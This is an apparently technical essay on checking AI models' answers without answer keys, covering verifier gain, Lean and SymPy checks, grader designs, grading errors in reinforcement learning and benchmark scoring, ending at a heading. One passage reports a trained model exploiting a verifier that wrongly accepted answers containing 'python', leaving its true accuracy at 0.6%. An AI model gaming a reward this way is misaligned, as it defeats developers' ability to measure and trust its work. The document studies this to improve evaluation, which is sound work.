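A completed Sudoku grid is correct if it keeps the digits printed in the puzzle and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Anyone can check these 27 groups without knowing how to solve a Sudoku. The logic problem 3-SAT is similar. The task is to set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Anyone can check a proposed assignment by reading through the list once, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid assignment for every long list that has one.

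There is no such shortcut for checking facts. If a model is asked for the boiling point of ethanol and answers 65 °C (the boiling point of methanol), a verifier has to know that ethanol boils at 78 °C, in which case it could have answered the question itself.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared how well models find solutions with how well they check them. The small model Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of their 3-SAT problems, but when it could write out its working, it rejected 98% of wrong assignments. A model that rejected everything would score 100% on that measure, so they also tested whether models could judge single conditions. Eleven of the twelve models had a balanced accuracy between 67% and 100%. However, models often ignored their own verdicts. When Ministral-3B was asked to solve a problem and given a wrong assignment it had rejected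 earlier, it gave that assignment as its answer 99.5% of the time. A developer who wants to use a model's checking should therefore run it as a separate step and act on the verdict.

How much work it takes to check an answer also depends on how much of the solution the answer contains. In a zebra puzzle, clues determine who stands where and what each person likes. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people in a line. The person who likes garlic is on the far left, the Thai person is somewhere to the right of the one who does magic tricks, and the Chinese person is between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles. The solver must name the Thai person's hobby, which is filmmaking. A judge could check a complete line-up against the clues one by one, but to check the single word "filmmaking" it has to solve the puzzle.

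Without a key, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, misjudged 42% to 46% of the answers to such puzzles and 10% to 39% of the answers to competition mathematics questions. The lowest error rates, 10% and 21%, came from a competition called AIME, where the two answering models got only 7% and 14% of the questions right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have made fewer mistakes. Current models are much stronger, but many competition answers are still a single number that a judge can't check without redoing most of the work.

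### Verifier gain

A team at New York University compared subjects more systematically. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters solved problems from nine task sets and judged each other's solutions without a key. The team measured how much a verifier helps if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They call this verifier gain:

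verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

precision = accuracy × recall / (accuracy × recall + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 36 correct ones and 9 wrong ones. Its precision is 36/45, or 80%, a gain of 40 points over the solver's accuracy. A verifier that is weaker in the subject might accept the same 36 correct answers but 60% of the wrong ones, which is also 36. Its precision is then 50%, a gain of only 10 points.

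A verifier that accepts every answer has a gain of zero, even if its accuracy is high because most of the answers are correct.

The formula overestimates the improvement when some questions are much harder than others. If the solver in the example always gets the same 40% of questions right and never solves the rest, the score stays at 40% no matter how often it tries again. On the unsolved questions, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues tested 144 solver-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per question, and found that pairs with a higher verifier gain did tend to improve more in practice.

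Gains were larger on school word problems, AIME problems, Sudoku and 3-SAT than on general knowledge, social science and two sets of science questions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between finding an answer and checking it. They argue that checking an answer to the knowledge questions takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one.

Matrix multiplication was an exception among the mathematical tasks. Lu and colleagues' claim that there is no shortcut for checking a product is true only of small matrices. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a program can choose a column r of random zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product fails each test with probability at least one half, so ten tests have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it. Ten tests take 160 multiplications for the 4 × 4 matrices in the study, while computing the product takes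 only 64. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, ten tests take 10 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the ordinary method.

The puzzles were also small. Each Sudoku had 12 empty cells, and the 3-SAT problems had at most eight variables, which allow at most 256 assignments. In the published sample, setting the variable d to true satisfies every condition. Solving puzzles this small is barely harder than checking a solution, so the theoretical gap between solving and checking can't fully explain the gains.

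A bigger weakness in the comparison between mathematics and science is that the science questions were multiple choice, while the word problems and AIME problems had numerical answers, so the format could account for some of the difference. One of the science sets also includes mathematics questions, and neither set separates physics from chemistry and biology. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that mathematics compares well with factual knowledge when there is no answer key, but it doesn't show how physics compares.

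Without a key, a verifier can also share the solver's misconceptions. Lu and colleagues found that the more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Gains from verification were smallest when models judged their own work.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has a kind of check that most other subjects lack, in which software accepts any valid proof without needing a reference proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and any the author has added, however long or unfamiliar the argument is.

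But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one its author had in mind. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a theorem about differences can mean something unintended. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept the proof. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is equivalent to the informal one.

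Checking a solution without an answer key can take a lot of work, as a result from October 2026 shows. OpenAI's AI produced a Lean proof that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists. Five experts reviewed it. In early November, they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean matched the standard ones (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was not the proof's validity but "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

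Most mathematical solutions are not written in Lean. A language model can translate them, but as White and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the translation is faithful. If it isn't, Lean's kernel may accept a proof of a different statement or reject a correct solution.

### Why most physics has no equivalent

Yang–Mills theory is unusual because mathematicians had worked out what a proof of its existence would have to show. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, note that physicists often calculate with concepts that lack formal definitions. Formal work has begun with the simplest cases, such as the theory of non-interacting particles that Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) constructed in Lean in *Formalization of QFT*. Peter Woit objected in *Formalization of QFT?* that the theories mathematicians had constructed in this way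 didn't correspond to any fundamental theory of the real world, and that the non-trivial ones had only two or three dimensions. The Yang–Mills proof has since overcome the limit on dimensions, but it covers only the theory without matter.

Lean can verify that a pendulum's period follows from an equation of motion, but not that the equation suits a pendulum released at 30° or that an exam question calls for the small-angle formula.

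Physicists do have quick partial checks. Suppose a ball of mass m₁ and speed v hits a resting ball of mass m₂ head-on, and no kinetic energy is lost. The second ball then moves off at speed 2m₁v/(m₁ + m₂). The table shows what a verifier could still determine without this formula.

| Check | Wrong answer it catches | Wrong answer it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The answer must have the dimension of a speed | 2m₁v | m₁v/(m₁ + m₂) |
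| A very heavy second ball should hardly move | 2m₂v/(m₁ + m₂) | m₁v/(m₁ + m₂) |
| With equal masses, the second ball should leave at speed v | m₁v/(m₁ + m₂) | 2m₂v/(m₁ + m₂) |
| Momentum and kinetic energy must stay the same | all of the above | 0 |

Together, the two conservation laws rule out every answer except the correct one and 0, which would mean the balls never collided. Few checks rule out this much. In the physics problems Kawada and Kellis used, the quick check was a sign or conservation condition, and it missed every wrong value with the right sign.

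Other subjects have both partial and complete checks. To find the sequence that pairs with a strand of DNA, a model has to swap each letter for its partner and reverse the order. Counting the letters is a quick check, but it doesn't detect a failure to reverse the order. In a family tree with known traits, a verifier can test every inheritance step and catch every wrong assignment of genes.

### Checking a derivation step by step

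Gao and colleagues tried to make partial checks more useful by applying them to each step of a solution. They used TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems. A model attempted each problem 50 times, and a program grouped equivalent answers by evaluating the final formulas at five test inputs. For each distinct answer, a language model then divided the solution into steps, wrote SymPy scripts to redo the calculations, and compared the results with the solution. Solutions averaged 8.2 steps, and 83% of the steps involved a script.

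Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, solved an average of 29.3% of the 11 research-level problems per attempt. Using SymPy to choose among its 50 attempts raised this to 54.5%, or six problems. Choosing the most common answer solved four, and having the model judge solutions without SymPy solved three. Perfect selection would have solved seven. These differences amount to only a few problems, and on the 14 problems one level easier, choosing the most common answer solved one more problem than using SymPy.

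In one published check, the solution to a cosmology problem needed the average of a quantity X over part of a bell curve with width σ. Its formula used σ² instead of σ, and redoing the integral in SymPy revealed the mistake. A dimensional check would have revealed it too, because the average must have the same unit as X, which σ has and σ² does not. (X is a pure number in this problem, but the argument still works if X is given a made-up unit.) The later algebra followed correctly from the wrong value, so the SymPy check also showed where the solution went wrong.

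The same example shows a limit of such scripts. The solution's last step should replace erfc(−y) with 1 + erf(y), but the printed result has 1 + erfc(y). The language model's script used erf, so SymPy confirmed a formula that isn't in the solution. This could be a misprint in the paper, but as with Lean, a program may correctly check a different statement from the one in the solution.

SymPy handles ordinary algebra and calculus well, but Gao and colleagues report that it can only partly check approximations and limits, and can't check general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals. Their verifier sometimes penalised correct steps because it couldn't check them.

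### When checking is easier than matching

Some answers that are hard to match to a key are easy to check against the question. A verifier can differentiate a proposed antiderivative and compare the result with the original function, so the free constant doesn't matter. It can multiply a proposed eigenvector by the matrix to check it, whatever the vector's length. It can also confirm a solution to an equation by substitution, but it would need a proof or a reliable key to confirm that a list of solutions is complete.

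The low mathematics scores on SCI-VerifyBench and similar benchmarks come from comparing answers, which can often take many forms, with a key. The claim that mathematics is hard to judge therefore applies at most to matching free-form answers to a key.

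## Whether each discipline needs its own verifier

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each discipline needs a verifier suited to it, but they built a single model, SCI-Verifier, for all disciplines. It slightly outscored GPT-5 on SCI-VerifyBench and judged mathematics better than chemistry. Developers can evidently raise the low scores in mathematics and physics a good deal without building separate verifiers, although separate ones might do better.

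### Three designs

Someone who has to grade answers in several sciences can build one verifier per discipline, train one general verifier on all the disciplines, or write a router that chooses a check based on the type of answer. Nobody seems to have compared the three designs on the same answers, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Separate verifiers make sense if disciplines differ mainly in their conventions. The letter k can mean the Boltzmann constant in physics and the rate constant in chemistry, and a verifier that handles only one subject is less likely to confuse the two. Its developers can also add specialised software and fix a fault without affecting other subjects. But every discipline has many types of answer. A chemistry verifier needs unit conversion for boiling points and algebra for rate laws, so it would duplicate much of the physics verifier.

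*Physics-R1*, which describes a model trained on physics problems, suggests that little of a discipline's verifier needs to be specific to the subject. Its verifier accepts a matching option letter, a number within 1% of the reference or an equivalent expression, and all three checks would work just as well in chemistry. The paper also compares this simple right-or-wrong reward with one that gave partial credit for features such as correct formatting and consistent dimensions, and a penalty for breaking conservation laws. The model trained with the simple reward scored 4.9 to 8.9 points higher on three of four open-ended benchmarks and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. The comparison used one training run for each reward. It is evidence against partial credit, but a verifier that accounted for more of the conventions of physics might still judge equivalence better.

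A general verifier can apply what it learns in one subject to others. In every subject it has to find the final answer in a long response and ignore its layout, and practice with formulas in mathematics should help with formulas in physics. But a language model without tools has to work out in text what a program could calculate exactly, such as whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. A weakness in a general verifier can also affect every subject at once.

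A router sends a quantity to a unit converter, an expression to computer algebra, a molecule to chemistry software and an explanation to a language model, whatever the discipline. The answer type can matter a lot even within mathematics. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based verifier could check, and separately on 2,000 whose answers were harder for the verifier to check. The same verifier gave the reward in both runs. The model's average on four standard mathematics tests rose from 48.2% to 58.3% in the first run and fell to 47.4% in the second. When a reward model (a language model that scores responses without a reference answer) replaced the rule-based verifier, the averages were 56.4% and 55.1%. The second set was therefore nearly as useful for training as the first, and the rule-based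 verifier caused the poor result in the second run.

With a router, someone has to write and maintain a check for each answer type. The router can also apply the wrong check, for instance by treating the interval (1, 2) as a point. Storing the answer type with each question would prevent most such mistakes, but a model can still reply with an equation when the reference answer is a number.

### Training one verifier on every subject

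Zheng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 14,000 labelled answers from all the subjects in their benchmark. Language models had supplied most of the labels. In the first stage, larger models judged answers and explained their verdicts. The team discarded long or badly structured explanations, kept only the closing summary from models that reason at length, and trained the small models to imitate what remained.

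The second stage was reinforcement learning. The verifier judged each answer several times and received a reward for a correct verdict, minus a penalty if its explanation was too long. The team left out items that were too easy or too hard, and balanced correct and wrong answers so that the verifier couldn't do well by guessing the more common verdict. Reinforcement learning gave poor results without the first stage, which gave fairly good results on its own.

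The table shows percentage accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench. Qwen3-8B is a general model built on the same base as SCI-Verifier-8B.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 61.6 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 86.2 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 90.8 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 |

Switching from Qwen3-8B to the 8B verifier, a single model shared across disciplines, moved mathematics from 4.2 points behind chemistry to 7.0 points ahead, a lead of about three standard errors. With the 4B verifier, mathematics led chemistry by 3 points, which could easily be chance. The switch to the 8B verifier left mathematics 6.8 points behind biology, the same gap as before.

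The shared verifier improved on Qwen3-8B by 12.6 points in mathematics and 18.0 in physics, but by only 1.4 in chemistry. If mathematics and physics needed their own verifiers, shared training would probably have helped them least. In chemistry, GPT-oss-120B scored 84.2%, higher than either version of SCI-Verifier, although Zheng and colleagues write that SCI-Verifier outperforms open models in all disciplines. These figures suggest that chemistry has the strongest case for separate treatment, and software that compares molecular structures might be enough.

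The results don't show how a verifier trained on a single discipline would have done. To find out, the team could train the same base model separately on each discipline's items and compare each resulting verifier with the shared one.

### Results on other benchmarks

SCI-Verifier's training and test data came from the same pipeline, with the same question sources, the same eight answering models and the same instructions for rewriting answers. The verifier may therefore have learned conventions specific to the benchmark, such as when a truncated Taylor series counts as correct. The team kept the training and test items separate but does not say whether it also split them by question. Each question had several responses, so the same question and reference answer could appear in both sets.

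Zheng and colleagues also tested their verifiers on VerifierBench, by Liu and colleagues, and on the hard set of the VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues. The next table gives total accuracy in per cent.

| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench (Yan), hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3 | 93.0 | 90.3 |
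| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 91.8 | 90.4 |

Despite the objection, most of SCI-Verifier-8B's improvement over Qwen3-8B seems to be real skill at grading. It made 46% fewer mistakes than Qwen3-8B on SCI-VerifyBench, the team's own benchmark, 52% fewer on VerifierBench and 38% fewer on the hard set. The gain in points was larger on SCI-VerifyBench, at 11.8 compared with 7.5 and 5.9 on the other two, but Qwen3-8B made more mistakes there, so there was more to gain.

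SCI-Verifier-8B is also less sensitive to changes in its prompt than the much larger Qwen3-235B. With a different prompt, it lost 0.6 points on the hard set, while Qwen3-235B lost 5.8.

The published scores are totals, so these outside results provide little information about individual disciplines. They support using a general verifier, but the only evidence for the reversal between mathematics and chemistry comes from SCI-VerifyBench.

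### How Beam's developers divided the work

To train its language model Beam, the company Reflection used SymPy to grade mathematics answers and a language model to judge science answers (*Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026).

For mathematics, the developers started with Math-Verify and found that it rejected correct answers in some common notations, such as sqrt(13) typed as plain text. It also accepted some wrong answers because it used the wrong parser. They fixed this by sending symbolic answers to the LaTeX parser and numbers to the parser for plain expressions, so the mathematics branch has its own small router. They also filtered out reference answers that SymPy couldn't parse, because the verifier would otherwise have fallen back on comparing strings.

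In the sciences, the judge was inconsistent about units, rounding and constants because the questions didn't specify them. The developers rewrote those questions to state the units, the precision and any constants.

They took extra steps with questions from online science forums. They rewrote each question, had a model solve it several times, and had the judge grade the attempts. The last step was a review to find the cause of any rejections. If several attempts agreed with each other but not with the reference answer, the reference was probably wrong. If a rejected answer made sense under another reading, the question was ambiguous. If the judge had graded equivalent answers differently, the grading was at fault. Otherwise, the question was just difficult.

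The developers avoided other problems by dropping questions that needed a proof, an explanation or several separate answers. They also normally limited answers to 200 characters so that a model couldn't hedge by listing alternatives. These restrictions make grading more reliable, but Beam got no practice with the excluded kinds of question in this part of its training.

Beam chooses the grader mainly by discipline, so a formula in a physics answer goes to the language model even when SymPy could check it. The report gives no error rates for either grader. It shows that a large training run can work with this approach, but choosing by answer type might have been more accurate.

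### One speed through a cascade

A cascade runs several checks in order and stops at the first one that determines whether the answer is correct. Suppose the reference answer is 3.51 m/s and a model answers 351 cm/s.

1. The parser separates the number 351 from the unit cm/s. It must keep the unit. Math-Verify strips units, so it would compare 351 with 3.51 and reject the answer.
2. The unit converter turns 351 cm/s into 3.51 m/s. If the model had written cm/s², the dimensions would differ and the cascade would reject the answer here.
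3. The numerical test finds no difference and accepts the answer, so the cascade stops. If the reference were 3.5 m/s, the difference would be 0.3%, and the verdict would depend on the tolerance.
4. A model judge sees only what the first three steps can't settle. If the model had boxed 351 without a unit, the judge could look for the unit in the rest of the response. It might find that the last line of working is in cm/s.
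5. A person reviews the answer if the judge gives different verdicts on repeated runs, or if the response uses both units without making clear which one applies.

The cascade works best if the early steps can reject answers as well as accept them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules accept 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong answers it receives. If every answer the rules don't accept goes to the judge, the cascade accepts 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 96% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Now suppose the rules can also reject 80% of the wrong answers outright, because their units can be converted to match the reference answer's and the values are still far apart. The judge then receives only 20% of the wrong answers, and the cascade accepts 2% of them overall. It still accepts 96% of correct answers,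 provided the rules never reject a correct answer outright.

### What grading errors do in training

A correct answer earns, on average, a reward equal to the verifier's recall, and a wrong answer earns one equal to its false-positive rate. The difference between the two, which Gupta and Joshi call J, measures how strongly the reward favours correct answers:

J = recall − false-positive rate

Suppose the two hypothetical disciplines have recalls of 85% and 97%, and both have a false-positive rate of 5%. Then J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, is 0.80 for the first and 0.92 for the second. If the errors are random, the training signal is about 13% weaker in the first discipline than in the second. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

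Accepting wrong answers tends to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment with J set to 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Errors with a pattern are different, because a model can learn to exploit them. In another experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. A model can also learn to avoid false negatives. If a verifier rejects speeds in cm/s, the model can easily switch to m/s. But if it rejects correct answers across a whole topic, no change of format will help, and progress stalls. A verifier that can't parse matrices would have roughly this effect on linear algebra.

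In their training experiment with Math-Verify and GPT-OSS-120B, Aggarwal and colleagues also tried general-verifier as a third source of rewards. Its makers had trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model to grade answers in many subjects. The table compares the trained model's average scores under all three.

| Source of the reward | Mostly numerical answers | Complicated answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
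| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Training with general-verifier made the model worse on complicated answers, even though that verifier had matched human judges on 82.7% of the disputed answers in Principia VerifyBench.

The published precision and recall suggest a reason. On those disputed answers, general-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 69 correct ones, but general-verifier also accepted 14 wrong ones and GPT-OSS-120B only 2. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Aggarwal and colleagues don't report which wrong answers earned rewards during training. Error rates also vary a lot with the answers being graded. On Tao and colleagues' set of hard-to-verify mathematics answers, general-verifier accepted only 49.5% of the correct ones.

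### How much error training can tolerate

Aggarwal and colleagues infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reach a much more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks, with unit tests as the verifier, and deliberately corrupted some of the verdicts. In the main experiment, they picked questions at random and reversed the verdicts on all the model's attempts at each one. With 20% of the questions corrupted, the final score was within one point of the score without errors, though the margin of error allows a loss of nearly 3 points. With 30%, the score was 2 points lower, and with 40% it fell substantially.

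Training can still work when a verifier sometimes reverses its verdicts. Suppose one of four attempts is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average gives the correct attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the verifier reverses all four verdicts, these become −0.75 and +0.25. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the original. At p = 20%, it is 60% as strong and still favors the correct attempt.

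Other kinds of error lowered the best score more. It was 0.900 without errors and 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of whole questions, but 0.864 when they reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts. When they replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion.

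The random errors were also new each time a question came up, so correct verdicts could outweigh them over time. A parser that can't read a certain fraction, however, rejects it every time, so the tolerance for random errors doesn't extend to many of the errors verifiers make with units, notation and algebra.

Plesner and colleagues ran one small test on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with 30% of the questions corrupted. Each setting had one training run, and the questions were multiple choice, so the test provides no evidence about free-form answers in physics or chemistry.

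Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflicting results concern different kinds of error. Random reversals of the grader's verdicts mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can exploit may ruin it. Wrong reference answers fall in between. Replacing 10% of the reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

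Some of the apparent tolerance may be specific to certain models. One Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when 40% of its training questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Even random rewards raised another Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, and researchers disagree about why. The survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

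It is also unsettled whether a developer should put precision first or maximise J. The choice matters for anyone thinking of using a language model instead of rules to grade physics answers, since the change would probably raise both recall and the false-positive rate. Plesner and colleagues tested unequal error rates but say that their design can't settle the question.

Tao and colleagues combined a rule-based verifier with a reward model. The verifier decides whether an answer's reward falls in the high or the low range, and the reward model ranks the answers within each range. For example, rejected answers might get between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The model being trained can then learn even from a group of answers that the verifier rejected entirely. After training on the problems that were hard to verify, it averaged 56.8% on the four standard tests, compared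 with 47.4% when trained with the rules alone and 55.1% with the reward model alone.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the model it grades improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. When training covers several sciences, developers would need these rates for each discipline and answer type, because a good average could hide a topic in which the verifier rejects nearly every correct answer.

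## Building and reporting a test that spans several disciplines

A grader that treats all disciplines alike can still make a model look weaker in one than in another, because the disciplines use different mixes of answer types. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both physics and chemistry. The grader accepts 98% of correct numbers, 80% of correct formulas and 5% of wrong answers of either kind. If 70% of the physics answers but only 10% of the chemistry answers are formulas, the model's measured scores are 69% in physics and 78% in chemistry. Test makers can reduce this distortion by asking for answers that are easy to grade, and they can correct for what remains by measuring the grader's errors.

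### Three ways to design the answers

In FrontierMath, every answer is a number or another object that SymPy can represent, such as a polynomial or a matrix. The prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) states the required type of answer and lists the available software versions. The model submits its answer through a separate tool, so the grader never has to search a long response for it.

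CritPt separates solving from formatting by having the model solve the problem in ordinary text before a second prompt gives it a code template to fill in. The grader checks whether numbers fall within the experts' tolerance and uses SymPy to compare formulas. If a formula is too complicated for SymPy or has too many equivalent forms, the model has to write a Python function instead. The grader runs that function on test cases that physicists chose, including extreme ones.

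CritPt's questions also state their conventions. One asks how closely the output of a small quantum circuit matches the intended state if each two-qubit gate fails with probability p. It numbers the qubits, defines the possible errors and specifies that the operations run from right to left. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* explains that when a question needs a yes-or-no answer, the makers combine it with related questions and give credit only if the model gets all of them right, which makes guessing harder.

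IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems, accepts answers in any form. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, objects that FrontierMath's restriction on the form of answers narrows the range of possible problems and leaves the grader vulnerable to small formatting errors. IMO-AnswerBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its grader, prompting it to extract the final answer and compare it with the key. For example, the grader should accept "all real numbers except −4" when the key has (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞).

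Luong and colleagues compared this grader with human experts on 800 solutions. It accepted 517 of the 525 correct solutions and 1 of the 275 wrong ones, a recall of 98.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Allowing for chance, the recall could be from about 97% to 99%, and the false-positive rate could be as high as 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written some of the solutions it graded, which could have made it lenient, although Chernyshev and colleagues saw no noticeable effect of this kind when they tested mathematics judges.

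These agreement rates depend on the questions as well as the grader. The team picked problems with short answers and reworded some others so that they had short answers too. The same model could not be expected to reach the same agreement on a test with long derivations or vague chemical descriptions.

Comparable figures don't seem to exist for FrontierMath or CritPt. The Yale audit gives some reason to doubt CritPt's grader, and the errors that Epoch AI found in FrontierMath show that a test can have wrong answer keys even when a program can check the answers.

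A test can use a language model to judge the form of an answer and ordinary code to check its value, which suits the strengths of each. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the model being tested returns a Python function containing either a formula or a mathematical construction. A language model first inspects the function for forbidden shortcuts, such as finding a root numerically or typing in a constant. A program that checks only for equal value would miss these, because a sufficiently precise decimal passes for the exact formula.

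### What easy grading leaves out

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade because the grader only has to read a letter, but it changes what the test measures. Aggarwal and colleagues took questions from the mathematics and engineering parts of SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, and kept those whose answers were equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. They asked the same questions without the options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The two Qwen models had reasoning turned on.

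| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| o3 | 69.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8 | 46.4 |

All five lost between 10 and 20 points. (The paper's text gives a smaller drop for o3, to 62.9, but that number is its average over a larger benchmark that includes other questions.) The order also changed. Qwen3-235B was level with o3 when the options were shown and 3.5 points behind without them.

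Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If o3 can derive 57.2% of the answers and guesses at random among ten options for the rest, it should score about 61.5% with options, but it scored 69.1%. Models can also work backwards from the options. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-235B reached the correct answer this way, but without the options it made a false assumption and overlooked a valid case.

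Some of the drop may also come from the grader, so the full difference may overstate how much the options help. o3 judged the answers given without options, and rejecting 5% of correct answers would have lowered its own score by about 3 points.

If a test's biology questions are multiple choice and its mathematics questions are not, a model could appear 10 to 20 points better at biology for that reason alone. Test makers could avoid this by using the same mix of formats in every discipline, but some subjects don't allow it. Few questions about how to synthesise a drug, for example, have a number as their answer. A check that takes less work is to ask a sample of questions in each discipline both with and without answer choices, and report the difference in scores.

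Rules about multi-part answers can have a similar effect. CritPt gives no credit unless every part is right, and Chernyshev and colleagues score their university problems the same way. If a grader recognises each correct part 95% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts a fully correct three-part answer only 86% of the time, so a discipline with more three-part questions will look harder.

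### Measuring the grader and correcting the score

To find out how much of a score gap between disciplines comes from the grader, the test's makers need its recall and false-positive rate in each discipline and for each answer type. They can draw a random sample of answers, have people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts, and count how many of the correct answers and how many of the wrong ones the grader accepted.

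They can then solve the measured-score formula for the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured score − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example, the measured score was 69.0%, the recall was 85% and the false-positive rate was 5%, so the corrected score is 0.64 / 0.80, or 80%. With a grader as good as the one for IMO-AnswerBench, the correction barely matters, raising the best model's score in that study from 80.0% to 81.2%.

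The corrected accuracy depends on how accurately the grader's recall and false-positive rate are known. If the recall is known only to be between 80% and 90%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.64 / 0.85 = 75% to 0.64 / 0.75 = 85%. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate matters less here because the model gives few wrong answers. Raising that rate from 2% to 8% lowers the result only from 81% to 79%. For a weak model, the false-positive rate matters more. If the measured score is 13%, the same increase lowers the estimate from 13% to 6%, while raising the recall from 80% to 90% lowers it by just over one point.

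A grader's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Lee and colleagues show that the same rates apply to every model, even when the models differ in accuracy, if the grader's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. But graders' decisions also depend on how an answer is written. In Chernyshev and colleagues' study, the best judge, o1, had an F1 score of 94.4 on solutions by a small Llama model and 86.1 on solutions by Qwen2.5-72B.

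Fiedler shows that correcting one model's score with a judge's error rates on another model can make a comparison much less accurate. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points ahead. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the rates measured on Qwen's solutions, Gemma fell 33 points behind, because using the same rates for both models divides the gap by recall minus the false-positive rate, a difference of 0.38 in this case. Correcting each model with its own rates removed most of this error, but the margin of error was then more than 50 points in either direction.

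The judges had to decide whether the reasoning led to the right option without seeing the key or the final answer, which is harder than comparing an answer with a key. The size of the error is therefore weak evidence about ordinary grading, but the same arithmetic applies to any grader that treats two models differently.

A grader's error rates on mathematics answers can't be used to correct a physics score unless someone has checked that they also hold in physics.

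### How many answers people need to label

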